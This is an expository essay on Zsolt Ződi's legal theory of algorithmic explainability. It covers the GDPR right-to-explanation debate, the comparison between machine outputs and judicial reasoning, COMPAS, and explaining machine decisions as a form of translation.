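# Zsolt Ződi on explaining algorithmic decisions and giving legal reasons

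## The demand for explanations and Ződi's narrower definition

Zsolt Ződi is a Hungarian legal theorist who studies the regulation of artificial intelligence and internet platforms. He is a research professor at the Ludovika University of Public Service in Budapest. From 1996 to 2013 he worked in legal publishing, first at Wolters Kluwer Hungary and then at Opten Informatics. His university profile, *Zsolt Ződi*, lists his main works in English: *Law and legal science in the age of big data*, *The limits of plain legal language*, *Algorithmic explainability and legal reasoning* (2022) and *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig 2025, Cambridge Law Journal). The 2022 article, which also has a Hungarian version, concerns software that makes or recommends decisions affecting a person's legal position. Ződi asks what kind of explanation such a decision needs, and whether that explanation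 can resemble the reasons a court gives.

### Technical explanations and legal reasons

A bank might use software to decide loan applications. In older software, a programmer wrote the rule, for instance that the bank refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of income. With machine learning, nobody writes the rule. The bank supplies records of past loans, including whether each borrower repaid, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit those records. The finished model turns a new applicant's details into a score, and the bank refuses applicants below a cut-off. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* says such systems are opaque because the decision procedure emerges from the interaction of code and complex training data. Typically even the designers cannot understand how it operates, which is why such a system is called a "black box".

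Engineers have developed methods, called "explainable AI", that partly explain the outputs of black-box models. Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. In the common additive form, the score is a baseline plus one contribution per input, f(x) = b + c₁ + … + cₙ. A loan applicant might learn that her short account history lowered her score by 30 points and her income raised it by 12. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. For example, she would have got the loan if her annual income had been €3,000 higher. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, presented counterfactual explanations as a response to the legal and technical barriers to exposing a model's inner workings.

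Lawyers expect a justification that states a norm, establishes the facts and shows how the norm applies to them. For example, the law forbids loans whose repayments exceed 40% of income, this applicant's repayments would reach 46%, and so the bank must refuse. Internet Policy Review's *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* likewise treats justifying reasons as what a legal explanation must supply. An attribution contains no norm, so the applicant learns that her account history counted against her but not whether the bank was entitled to use it.

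### From the 1995 Directive to the GDPR

European law addressed automated decisions well before machine learning became common. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right applied to decisions that had legal or significant effects and evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Article 12 added a right to learn about the logic involved in the automated processing of one's data. Ződi reads the two articles as separating serious automated decisions, which people could refuse, from ordinary processing, which they could only ask about.

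Scholars wrote a good deal about these provisions, but Ződi finds that hardly anyone used them. The few automated procedures then in operation gave people little reason to use them. Speed cameras that read the number plate and start the fining process, such as Hungary's VÉDA system, rely on a few values that a driver can check. The driver receives the fine as an ordinary official decision, with reasons in the usual form, and can appeal to a human being.

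The Directive's successor, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the controller (the organisation responsible for the processing) to at least provide human intervention and let the person express a view and contest the decision.

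That list does not include an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) comes closer, with a right of access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Only recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals form the preamble of an EU law and create no duties themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. These provisions are still in force, although the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position on simpler data protection rules in October 2026.

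In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to explanation. They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Before a credit decision, a lender can describe only the system, including the types of data it considers, the purpose of the score and the likely effect on interest rates. Afterwards, the lender can also give the applicant's score, the data that went into it and their weights. People who claimed a right to explanation meant an explanation of the specific decision after it was made. Wachter and colleagues found no binding basis for such a right, and added that the legislature seemed to have dropped it on purpose, since an earlier draft had contained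 it. They found only a "right to be informed" about the system. They also argued that recital 71, even if binding, would have helped only people subject to the narrow class of decisions that Article 22 covers.

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé replied in the same year and the same journal, arguing for what they called a right to legibility. They read Articles 13 to 15 and Article 22 together and argued that information is "meaningful" only if the person can understand both how the algorithm is built and how the organisation uses it. They also interpreted Article 22 more broadly, so that it would still cover decisions with only nominal human involvement.

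The two sides gave different weight to the same few words, and neither had a decisive text. Regulators tried a practical compromise. SCL's *Automated decisions based on profiling* quotes guidance that a company should "find simple ways" to tell people the rationale or the criteria behind a decision, without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm. SCL notes that a company can do this only if it knows the criteria, and to that extent its algorithm is not a black box. Other scholars doubted the value of the right itself. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, in a 2017 article cited in Edwards's 2020 slides *A Legal Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision Making?*, state in their subtitle that a right to an explanation is not the remedy people are looking for.

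Ződi called the case against the right very convincing, noted that others disputed it, and concluded that nobody could say for certain whether explainability was part of the law in force. The EU's Court of Justice has since issued rulings relevant to the dispute, but Loredan's *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (2026) still calls the requirement fundamental "yet controversial".

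Ződi himself complains that the whole discussion started in the wrong field. In his view, the purpose of data protection law is to regulate how organisations collect, store, use and pass on personal data. A right to explanation goes far beyond that, because it sets a requirement for substantive decisions about people's rights. Those decisions do use personal data, but so does every decision about a person. One can answer that European data protection law has long covered more than the handling of data, since the 1995 Directive already regulated decisions. Still, his complaint explains why lawyers argued over whether "the logic involved" means the logic of a system or of a single result. A specialist in administrative law would have begun by asking what reasons the decision-maker owes.

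### Why people ask more of machines

People generally accept that a judge may follow the procedure, examine the case with care, give coherent reasons and still reach a result that is not entirely just. Nor do they usually hold a doctor responsible when a patient fails to recover, provided the doctor followed the established protocols. Ződi observes that people do not, by contrast, tolerate errors by machines, and are not satisfied that a machine followed the rules if the result is bad. This attitude is called algorithmic aversion, and he offers several reasons for it.

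One source of the demand for explanations is the force of code as a means of control. Ződi takes this idea from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who compared code to architecture. A driver can break a speed limit and argue about it later, but a user can't bypass or dispute an online form's refusal to accept an entry. Another source is the arbitrariness of numbers. A model that learns from patterns in data draws boundaries at particular quantities, and people accept an arbitrary boundary more readily when a human has drawn it.

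Algorithmic decisions also drift away from the values that should govern them. Ződi's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. It was at issue in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis* (2016). The values that guide sentencing are set out in legislation, but the program's prediction is based on data about thousands of earlier cases, and after a while those data alone determine the result.

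Another reason is that the demand has spread to private contracts. Banks and employment platforms once seldom, if ever, explained their refusals, and Ződi asks why people should expect an explanation when software makes the decision. The last reason is that some results have no common-sense explanation. Here he draws on *The Black Box Society* (2015), in which the legal scholar Frank Pasquale discusses the short reasons American lenders give for refusals, such as "too many active accounts". The applicant learns that this factor mattered more than others, but little about how the lender weighed them.

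Ződi draws these reasons mostly from legal theory, and they are interpretations, not empirical findings. They also call for different remedies. The force of code and its reach into private dealings are problems of power, and even a perfectly clear explanation of a refusal would leave the bank as powerful as before. An explanation could most directly address the complaint that algorithmic decisions lack a common-sense story.

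### An overloaded word

Explainability nevertheless became the answer to all of these worries, and Ződi argues that the word has become "semantically overloaded" as a result. Its meanings built up in stages. In the debate about big data, people wanted to know which data lay behind a prediction about them and to have a chance to contest it. From the middle of the 2010s, the debate turned to artificial intelligence and to outputs that ordinary people could not understand. By the end of the decade, the concern had moved on to internet platforms, whose users depend on processes they cannot see. The word had become so broad that the passage on explainability in the 2019 ethics guidelines of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence covers a system's technical processes, the related human decisions, the design choices and the reasons for deploying the system.

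Ződi first finds it unclear what an explanation should cover. It may be a whole system, as when a user wonders what happens to a post after she clicks "publish". It may also be the rules and the input data, or a single output.

It is also unclear what the explanation should prevent. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), distinguished three obstacles to understanding. An algorithm's owner may keep it secret, its rules may be too many and too interdependent for anyone to follow, or the statistical relationship it relies on may be easy to identify but make no sense. Suppose a lender's model marks down people who apply late at night. If the lender disclosed this, refused applicants would understand the rule but still have no sensible explanation of why the hour mattered.

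Explanations also serve different purposes. Ződi follows Thomas Grant and Damon Wischik (2020) in listing guidance for future conduct, grounds for a challenge, and the legitimacy of the decision-maker or the whole system. An explanation can serve one of these purposes but not another. For example, a counterfactual about €3,000 of income helps the applicant with the next application but doesn't show whether the bank acted lawfully. Ződi notes that the reasons in a legal decision serve all these purposes together.

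### Ződi's definition and its limits

Ződi would narrow explainability by moving most of what is demanded of it to other terms. Transparency should cover whole systems and processes, as well as secret algorithms. Accountability should mean that a human being always answers for a result. He treats "interpretability" as the engineers' synonym for explainability. Lawfulness, fairness and non-discrimination are demands on the content of a decision, so he would keep them out of explainability, which is a formal and procedural concept. Explainability then applies only to the individual outputs of black-box systems, where complexity or a non-intuitive result makes the output hard to understand. It requires that people can trace each such output back to an ordinary explanation that satisfies common sense.

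Ződi claims two advantages for this narrower definition. First, a single output is comparable to a single judgment, so legal theory's long study of how judges justify decisions becomes relevant. Second, an explanation is a piece of language, so the equally long effort to make law comprehensible is relevant too. The definition also has a practical benefit that he does not stress, which is that people who ask why they were refused can no longer be given a general brochure about the system.

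Ződi's definition is less narrow than it looks, because it includes recommendations to judges and officials, such as a COMPAS score, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Form and substance are also not fully separate, since an explanation that must satisfy common sense has to meet some standard of content. Ződi says that lawfulness, fairness and non-discrimination set the minimum for an acceptable explanatory story.

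Ződi's definition leaves out patterns that are visible only across many decisions. In 2016, ProPublica journalists found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the COMPAS program had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The program's maker disputed that way of measuring fairness. Whichever measure is used, no defendant could have discovered the disparity from even a clear explanation of his own score, because finding it required comparing many defendants' scores. A right to an explanation alone would therefore not reveal such patterns, which Ződi's scheme leaves to transparency, accountability and anti-discrimination law.

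## Whether a machine can give reasons as a judge does

Ződi starts from the intuition that when software affects someone's legal position, that person expects reasons like those a court gives. He then lists six features of a judge's reasoning and argues that machine decisions lack each of them.

The comparison relies on a contrast drawn by Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who studies how computing changes law. In her account, modern law developed around printed text. People read a text in order and disagree about what it means, so law came to depend on interpretation, reflection and argument. Lawyers ask what a norm means for a human action, and what the action means in light of the norm. Data-driven systems have a different grammar, and "its building blocks are information and behaviour, not meaning and action", a line Ződi and Bódig also quote. A model that marks down late-night loan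 applications uses the hour only as a value that correlates with default. A lawyer would ask what the applicant was doing, and might learn that she is a nurse who had just finished a shift.

Hildebrandt's research project on computational law, COHUBICOL, connects this dependence on text with legal protection. It finds that people can contest legal concepts because natural language is ambiguous. A word like "reasonable" has no fixed boundary, so a person can argue against a reading that harms her. On this view, vagueness is useful to the people a rule affects, but a programmer has to remove it. COHUBICOL's *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity* adds that norms which nobody can contest in court are not legal norms but "discipline, management or administration".

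### The six features

A judge usually has some room for choice, and her reasons partly explain why she chose one outcome when the law would have allowed another. Ződi says a program following fixed rules has no such room. A statistical model can at best yield an account of the correlations behind its output, and even if people understand that account, it will not describe anyone weighing arguments.

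The second feature is that legal rules are written in human language. The legal community settles what the words mean, and may narrow or widen a word's meaning for a particular case. In software, the programmer settles the meaning in advance, so if a lending rule refers to "income", somebody has decided whether child benefit counts before anyone applies. An applicant can dispute the programmer's reading, but the program can apply only that one.

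Courts also present facts as a story, which must be believable as well as supported by evidence. Hungarian judges often describe an account as "true to life" or the opposite, and Ződi thinks they are comparing it with the stories people ordinarily tell. A machine has only data, which it compares with earlier data. He thinks that data can outline a story or make it more credible, but mean nothing by themselves. A judge who relies on what normally happens will be less likely to believe a true but unusual account, a drawback that Ződi does not dwell on.

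The fourth feature is the "hermeneutic circle", which Ződi takes from the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer and from Wolfgang Fikentscher, who applied it to law. A judge selects and describes the facts with legal concepts in mind, and interprets the law in light of those facts. Suppose a statute forbids lending to people in "financial difficulty", and an applicant missed three payments while in hospital. The statute makes the missed payments relevant, and the hospital stay then raises the question of whether "difficulty" includes a temporary interruption. According to Ződi, a machine cannot bend the norm or the facts in this way, and can only establish whether a value falls within a range. He grants that machine learning has a circularity of its own, because data form the rules and new data keep reshaping them, but he finds that it lacks the human level of abstraction.

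Judges write to persuade the parties and to show other people how to behave in future. Ződi argues that a machine's decision cannot be forward-looking in this way because it always derives from earlier data. Some systems give unpredictable outputs, but he compares that to chance rather than to a decision to encourage or discourage a kind of behaviour.

The last feature, which Ződi calls perhaps the most important, is the use of shared narratives and metaphors. Judges look beyond the statute to political statements, scholarship and public opinion. Hungarian judges quite often interpret a law by its purpose, a method that Article 28 of the country's constitution expressly mentions. Ződi asks how a machine could deal with such material. He adds that a model may rely on correlations that don't appear in any of the stories people tell.

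These six arguments do not all concern the same kind of machine. The points about fixed rules and coded interpretations describe conventional software, but Ződi uses "explainability" only for black-box systems, in which no programmer has written down what "income" means. The judge in the comparison also has a larger role than many people who make legal decisions. An official who issues parking fines has little discretion, sets no example for later cases and needs no metaphors, yet can still give adequate reasons. A machine decision could therefore lack several of the six features and still have reasons good enough for its purpose.

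### Two versions of the conclusion

Ződi published the argument in English and Hungarian in the same year but put the conclusion differently in each. In the English abstract, Ződi (2022) writes that algorithmic legal decisions "should follow the pattern of legal reasoning". Norms and facts become data for the algorithm, and its output must then become "a proper legal justification" again. In the Hungarian version, Ződi treats the legal pattern as a starting point and advises against copying it rigidly. He concludes that nobody can justify machine decisions in the traditional sense and that people can only explain them, by a kind of translation.

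The Hungarian version presents a choice between forbidding machines to make decisions about people's rights and giving up the imitation of legal reasoning to find other ways to explain decisions. Ződi calls a ban tempting, but he declines to consider it seriously and suspects it may already be too late for one. He prefers the second option.

The difference could matter to someone who receives a refusal. If machine decisions must follow the legal pattern, a refusal letter that states no norm is defective. If the pattern is only a starting point, a clear account of the data and the procedure might be enough.

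This may not be a change of view, because the comparison rests on the abstract and notes of the English version, and an abstract leaves out qualifications. The notes do suggest the same view as the abstract. One describes facts, laws and the inference from one to the other as constant elements of decisions in almost every legal system. The notes also repeatedly cite a chapter by Henrik Palmer Olsen, Jacob Livingston Slosser and Thomas Troels Hildebrandt (not Mireille Hildebrandt), which the Hungarian notes never cite. These three scholars would require machines to give the same reasons that the law requires of human officials.

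The two conclusions are compatible if the English abstract describes the letter's form and the Hungarian conclusion is that this form does not make the letter a justification in the full sense. A letter can have the outward form of a legal justification even though no one deliberated as a judge does. Whether the Hungarian conclusion is right depends on what makes a reason count.

### Whether the reasons must be the real ones

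Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023) hold that the reasons that matter in law are motivating reasons, meaning factors that favour a decision and that the decision-maker "actually considered". They reject the comparison between a black-box system and a human brain. People reviewing an official's decision ask for her reasons, not for a biochemical account of her brain, which would justify nothing. They ordinarily accept her answer as revealing those reasons and examine the decision on that basis. In this sense a human being is not a black box, whereas a machine has no motivating reasons to reveal.

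The argument is strongest when someone appeals. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her short account history, and she proves that the bank got the dates wrong. If the account history really led to the refusal, the bank now has grounds to change its decision. If software merely attached that reason to a score that came from something else, the score stands and the software can attach another reason. Courts also sometimes examine the real purpose of a decision. EU courts can annul a measure for misuse of powers if an institution used a power for an improper purpose, even if its stated reasons were respectable.

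Slosser and Olsen replied in Internet Policy Review in 2025. They agree that a legal explanation must supply justifying reasons, but deny that these reasons have to come from a motivation. An official's motivation is hidden in her mind and may have nothing to do with what legally justifies the decision. An official who has to elaborate on a decision reconstructs the institution's reasons, not her own. A caseworker who takes over a retired colleague's file does this routinely, and can defend a refusal without knowing what the colleague was thinking. Slosser and Olsen add that people tend to invent explanations for their own conduct afterwards, and that this weakness is a major reason why legal systems require reviewable reasons. They see no further requirement for a machine to meet if its justifying reasons are as good as a human's.

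Slosser and Olsen's position builds on their earlier chapter with Thomas Hildebrandt, which proposes evaluating explanations by something like a Turing test, where readers assess a text without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it. A plausible but false reason could pass such a test. They recognise this danger and want institutions robust enough to guard against "persuasive, yet false explanations" from any source. To do so, an appeal body would need access not only to the text but also to the file, and probably to other decisions by the same system.

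The sociologist Elena Esposito supports a similar view in *Transparency versus explanation*. She observes that people explain themselves without disclosing their neural connections. She argues that algorithmic explanations likewise need to offer reformulations that make sense to their recipients, and need not expose the machine's operations.

Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The black box problem revisited*, go further and dismiss much of the problem. They separate four complaints about black-box systems: opacity, strangeness, unpredictability and a lack of justification for their decisions. To address opacity, they imagine an algorithm that recommends sentences for repeat offenders. Its designers know that it searches for patterns in past cases, but not which pattern settled a given case. They argue that people know even less about a judge's mind, citing psychological research suggesting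 that most human decisions arise unconsciously and that people reason mainly to defend them afterwards. They conclude that if the law accepts a judge's justification after the fact, it can accept one for a machine's decision.

They also sketch a system that would work this way. An "intuitive" module learns from past cases and proposes a decision. A "rational" module then uses formal logic to work backwards from the proposal and look for a legal justification. If it finds none, the system rejects the proposal and tries again, or modifies the proposal until it finds one. The law would then constrain the result, which an explanation added afterwards would not do.

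The more often the second module fails to find a justification, the more it constrains the first. In contested areas of law, it may seldom fail. Ződi mentions HYPO, an older program by Kevin Ashley that took the facts of a trade-secrets dispute and produced precedents for both sides. A module with that ability could defend almost any proposal in a close case. The psychological evidence is also less decisive than it looks. Even if a judge's first view of a case comes from intuition, she may abandon it when she tries to write the judgment and finds she can't defend it. The feedback between the two modules imitates this process.

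Brożek and colleagues acknowledge that their argument leaves the justification problem genuine for anyone who holds, as they say Kant did, that a decision gets its justificatory force from the way someone reaches it. Ződi holds this view. In a 2025 article on chatbots in legal work, he argues that if only the quality of the result mattered, legal procedure would not need such detailed safeguards. He compares a machine decision to a coin toss, which is acceptable in many situations but not in those with moral weight.

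Brożek and colleagues think that algorithms would still seem strange to people even if they gave good justifications, because people make sense of one another by attributing beliefs and intentions, and cannot easily do this with an algorithm once they know how it works. Brożek and colleagues conclude that explanations should be judged more by psychological criteria, such as understanding and trust, than by technical ones. This fits the algorithmic aversion that Ződi describes, but it explains why people want reasons from machines and does not show that machines cannot give them.

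### Chatbots and Ződi's later argument

In 2022 Ződi wrote that machines do not speak the language, even with language-processing tools, and that they cannot use metaphors or narratives. ChatGPT appeared that November. Language models now write fluent legal reasons, with a statement of facts, an interpretation of the rule and analogies to other cases, and can rewrite them for a layperson or an appeal court. Much of the six-point comparison is therefore out of date as a description of what machines can produce.

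The 2025 article accepts much of this. Ződi describes how a Reuters journalist asked ChatGPT to explain a "well-founded fear of persecution" in asylum law. Her husband, an immigration lawyer, found the answer entirely correct and clearer than some lawyers' writing. Ződi also mentions the New York lawyers whom a court fined for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. He sees uses for chatbots in drafting, summarising and giving basic legal information to people who have had no access to it. But he argues that even a chatbot that made no mistakes should be kept out of some decisions.

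Ződi has two main objections, neither of which better performance would remove. The first is that a model, unlike a human decision-maker who has free will and accounts for a choice, has no will and is not a moral agent. The second is that people use language as members of a community, with shared values and experience of the world, while a model generates text from statistical probabilities. He borrows the linguist Emily Bender's phrase "stochastic parrot" for such a system.

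Some of the supporting arguments are still about performance, and they are weaker. Ződi says that a chatbot works linearly, since the user supplies facts already arranged as a story and the model answers word by word. But current models often generate long intermediate text before they answer, in which they can return to the facts after finding a rule or identify a missing document. That at least resembles the movement between norm and facts that he describes. He also says that a machine takes only legal texts into account, but earlier in the article he attributes the remaining errors of specialised legal chatbots to their general training text.

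Ződi anticipates the objection that higher courts, too, often decide from documents alone. He answers that the judge has met the parties or their representatives at some point, and brings a knowledge of life and of typical cases. The judge's knowledge does come from a different source than a machine's, but a reader would not necessarily find that difference in the written reasons.

Ződi's argument from authority is harder to answer. People take a dispute to someone whose decision they will accept even if they lose, not to a small child or a stranger. A machine could write a flawless judgment and still lack that standing. The same applies to guiding future conduct, and Ződi asks what sort of democracy would let a machine set the standards in place of the political community or the judges it has authorised. But this argument is about who may decide, and it leaves open whether a machine can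 write good reasons, since a judge with full authority could sign a machine's draft.

Ződi regards that as the more realistic danger. He wants clear rules, perhaps in a code of ethics, on the types of case and stages of work in which lawyers may use chatbots, and on the checks they must apply. He is stricter about decisions themselves than he was in 2022, when he declined to consider a prohibition. He now says that chatbots must never decide cases in which the law judges past human conduct and the judgment has moral weight.

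### Courts as the yardstick

The prohibition covers what Ződi calls "lawyers' law", of which criminal law is the model case. He contrasts lawyers' law with compliance rules, such as traffic rules and product standards, which set out in advance what people and companies must do, often in measurable terms. He thinks machines can apply such rules well.

In their Cambridge Law Journal article, Ződi and Bódig discuss technology that makes a violation impossible or very difficult, such as a GPS-equipped golf cart that cannot leave its permitted path. They expressly set aside predictive technologies in legal decision-making, so the article does not revise the comparison between machines and judges. But they also criticise legal theory for a "court-centric" bias. They find it reasonable to assume that theoretical problems in traditional fields like contract, property and criminal law end up as problems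 of legal reasoning in court. However, modern states also govern through large bodies of technical regulation, where legislators and regulators matter more and disputes have less influence on the rules.

The criticism applies to Ződi's own method in 2022. He compared machines with judges, although many of the decisions that concerned him, such as refusing loans and rejecting job applicants, are made by companies and offices that seldom gave reasons like a court's before they used software. For a routine welfare claim, a fairer comparison is with a competent official, who states the rule and the relevant facts, applies the rule to those facts and explains how to appeal. A machine can come much closer to that standard than to the reasoning of a supreme court. A judge is the right comparison for criminal sentencing, where Ződi's objections are strongest.

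Ződi and Bódig also point out that control by code shifts the focus of regulation from the people whose conduct the code constrains to those who design, own and supervise the technology. Much the same is true of a lending model. Someone at the bank chose the training data and the cut-off score for reasons that a person can state and defend. Comparing the model with a judge, who gives reasons one case at a time, makes these earlier choices easy to overlook.

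## Translating machine outputs into legal justifications

Even if a machine cannot reason as a judge does, someone still has to tell an applicant why the bank refused her. Ződi treats this as a problem of translation, because the explanation has to put a decision based on quantities into the words the applicant needs without changing its meaning.

### Translation in law

In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation*, the linguist Roman Jakobson distinguished three ways of interpreting a verbal sign. Intralingual translation rewords it in the same language, as when "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor". Interlingual translation expresses it in another language. Intersemiotic translation expresses it in a nonverbal system of signs, as when a director turns a novel into a film.

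Ződi treats ordinary legal reasoning as intralingual translation. He draws on Miklós Szabó, a legal theorist at the University of Miskolc, who describes legal work as a series of transformations of texts. In *Linguistic Conditions of Access to Law and Fair Process*, Szabó (2018) distinguishes two chains of transformations that meet in the text of the decision. One runs from the text of a statute, through a reading that fits the case, to the judgment. The other starts with an event, which officials reconstruct as facts and then fit to legal categories.

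Szabó's research group recorded police interrogations to see how everyday speech becomes legal language. One suspect admitted pushing a woman and, asked about injuries, answered in broken phrases that the stairway was so dark that "you see almost nothing". In the official record, the suspect states in full sentences that there was no visible injury and does not mention the darkness. The omission matters because the suspect could have missed an injury in the dark. Human officials therefore lose information too, even when they translate within a single language. Szabó adds that after several retellings a layperson learns the official version by heart and recognises it as her own story.

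A machine decision requires intersemiotic translation both before and after it. People first turn norms and facts into data, and afterwards someone has to turn the output back into language, which Ződi calls back-translation. Jakobson's definition of intersemiotic translation covers only the step from words to other signs, so Ződi stretches it by including the step back. He acknowledges that scholars have widely criticised Jakobson's threefold division of translation, but finds it good enough for his purpose.

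### What the explanation should be equivalent to

The central question in translation theory is equivalence, or sameness of meaning between a source and its translation. Jakobson thought equivalence was seldom complete. To translate "I hired a worker" into Russian, a translator must decide whether the worker was a man or a woman and whether the hiring was completed. The Russian sentence doesn't show whether the English had "a worker" or "the worker". If translators repeatedly translated such an isolated sentence back and forth, it could lose its original content entirely. Jakobson cites a colleague who compared this loss to a series of unfavourable currency exchanges.

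Data formats force similar choices. If a database accepts only "employed" or "unemployed", a clerk has to pick one for a seasonal worker, and nobody who later reads the entry can tell that the clerk hesitated. Jakobson also observed that a message loses less in translation when it has a richer context, which supports Ződi's later advice to explain more than the result alone.

Ződi wants equivalence at every stage, from the input data through the machine's operations to the output and its explanation. He considers it obvious that the explanation should match the original rules and principles rather than the algorithm's data and operations. He gives little argument for this, but it follows from his view that people have a right to understand how decisions about them derive from the rules they are expected to follow. An account of the operations alone, such as a feature attribution, would leave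 out those rules.

The drawback of this choice is that the explanation has to go back beyond the data to the norm. This puts it at the end of a chain of translations, and Ződi warns that such a chain can completely distort the original message.

### Speed cameras and COMPAS

With a speed camera, only a few steps lead from the legal norm to the justification. The norm forbids driving faster than 60 km/h, and because it contains a number, a programmer can encode it almost unchanged. The camera measures a car at 72 km/h, the software compares that speed with the limit, and the authority writes to the owner that the car was travelling at 72 km/h where the limit was 60.

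Ződi notes that these systems usually tolerate speeds up to about 10% over the limit, so the software acts only above 66 km/h. The encoded rule therefore differs from the one on the sign. But a single sentence can explain the difference, and Ződi thinks drivers should know about it.

Even a numerical rule leaves the programmer some choices. Ződi cites an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed data from one car's commute and asked each to write software that issued tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Among other things, the programmers had to decide whether a minute of continuous speeding was one offence or many.

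COMPAS, the reoffending-risk program, involves much more translation. The judge asks, in ordinary language, whether the defendant is likely to commit another crime. Software can learn only from recorded data, so a new arrest within a set period, often two years, stands in for "another crime". This already changes the meaning, because the police never catch some offenders and sometimes arrest innocent people. The program also represents the defendant as a set of questionnaire answers and criminal record entries. In *Freezing the future and scaling the past*, Hildebrandt describes how the company behind COMPAS trained an algorithm on past cases with 137 potentially relevant features, seven of which turned out to correlate strongly with reoffending.

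The program then gives the new defendant a score. Ződi describes it as a percentage, but COMPAS reports a number from 1 to 10 that ranks the defendant against a reference group. It labels scores of 8 to 10 "high". An 8 therefore does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. A careful back-translation would state what share of people with similar scores were rearrested, and over what period. A judge who sees only "high risk" may take it as a description of this defendant's character. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court corrected what Ződi would call the back-translation by requiring a written warning that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.

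COMPAS also exposes a difficulty in Ződi's choice of the norm as the standard. If the developers encoded the norm badly, an explanation that matches the norm will misdescribe what the program did. The defendant needs an explanation that matches the program, because it reveals the error and shows that the norm doesn't support the decision. One explanation can match both only if the first translation, from norm to data, was good.

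### Lessons from plain legal language

Ződi studied attempts to simplify legal writing in his 2019 article *The limits of plain legal language* and returned to the subject in 2022. He writes that Napoleon and Jeremy Bentham saw understandable law partly as a weapon against privileged groups who profited from obscurity. People now suspect programmers and companies with secret algorithms of the same thing. Ződi thinks there is some truth in this, but that obscurity has several causes. For example, lawyers often write obscurely because they are trying to be unambiguous.

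Ződi concludes that no single fix makes a text understandable. Removing foreign words and shortening sentences helps up to a point, but then real examples, checklists and other supporting material work better. By analogy, a technical method of explaining a model can be a good start but never the whole solution.

Legal drafting also shows that precision competes with clarity. The more contingencies a contract or statute provides for, the harder it is to read, and drafters sometimes abandon a complicated solution because they cannot explain it. Ződi expects the same conflict with algorithms, which can handle many more parameters than a person can follow.

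The conflict is not always severe. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. In about 67% of cases, the formula correctly predicted whether the defendant would be arrested again within two years, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. A court that used the formula instead of COMPAS would have lost no accuracy on that measure.

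Ződi also recommends that explanations use a style close to ordinary language, and points out that the parties, specialists and the general public need different accounts of the same decision. A machine could generate a separate account for each. He does not discuss how to keep these accounts consistent, although each additional one is another translation that can go wrong.

### What an explanation should contain

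Ződi concludes from this that every explanation of a machine decision should contain three elements. The first is the institutional and value context. The organisation should explain why it introduced the algorithm, what procedure came before it, which values and interests guide the decisions, and which rules it took into account or turned into code.

The second element is the data, both about the person and from outside sources such as earlier cases. The organisation should describe the types of data in a way that tells a believable story about how it used them. It need not list every item, but it must supply them all on request.

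The third is the step-by-step decision process. For neural networks, Ződi mentions visual methods such as gradient-based attribution, which measures how strongly small changes in each input affect the output, and class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classification. Whether such pictures are acceptable as explanations in legal matters is, in his view, one of the hardest dilemmas of the near future. He thinks the pictures could be an option for both experts and laypeople if the law allows parallel explanations for different audiences.

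In the loan example, the bank might write that loan officers used to decide alone and that it introduced scoring to treat applicants consistently. It would also say that it compared the applicant's income and account history with past borrowers' records, and explain how each factor changed her score and what the cut-off was. She would learn much more from this than from "insufficient account history".

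The letter could still omit the most important point, that a particular rule justified this refusal on these facts. Ződi's list mentions the rules as part of the context, but none of its three elements requires the bank to say this. His standard of equivalence with the norm seems to require such a statement, as does the English abstract. For example, the bank might write that its policy requires two years of account history and that the applicant has eight months. The EU's Court of Justice has since set its own standard for an adequate explanation.

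### A limit on what machines may decide

Some decisions can't be explained in any such letter. Where no objective measure exists for the outcome, Ződi would reject every solution that people can't explain through everyday stories. He places legal decisions in this category because they are moral and depend on practical wisdom. He concludes that machines should make only those legal decisions that can still be explained through ordinary narratives at the end of the chain of translations, even if some of the machines' abilities go unused. He denies that this proposal is radical, since in his view it means only that the approach of the natural sciences has no place in morality.

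The contrast is clear for a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans, because doctors can find out whether it was right. Credit and sentencing are harder to classify. A lender can measure whether borrowers repay, so it could argue that its model falls outside the limit. The best reply is that the limit applies to the decision, not the prediction behind it. No measurement can establish that six years is the right sentence, and a lender seldom learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

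### Too much precision, or too much persuasion

Esposito thinks that explanations need not expose a machine's operations, so she would object to the step-by-step element. In law, she fears that machines will explain too much and too precisely. Like COHUBICOL, she holds that people can contest legal reasons because these are ambiguous. An algorithm's argument, as she describes it, is a series of formal steps. The recipient can look for an error in a step but cannot challenge the interpretation, because the machine did not interpret anything.

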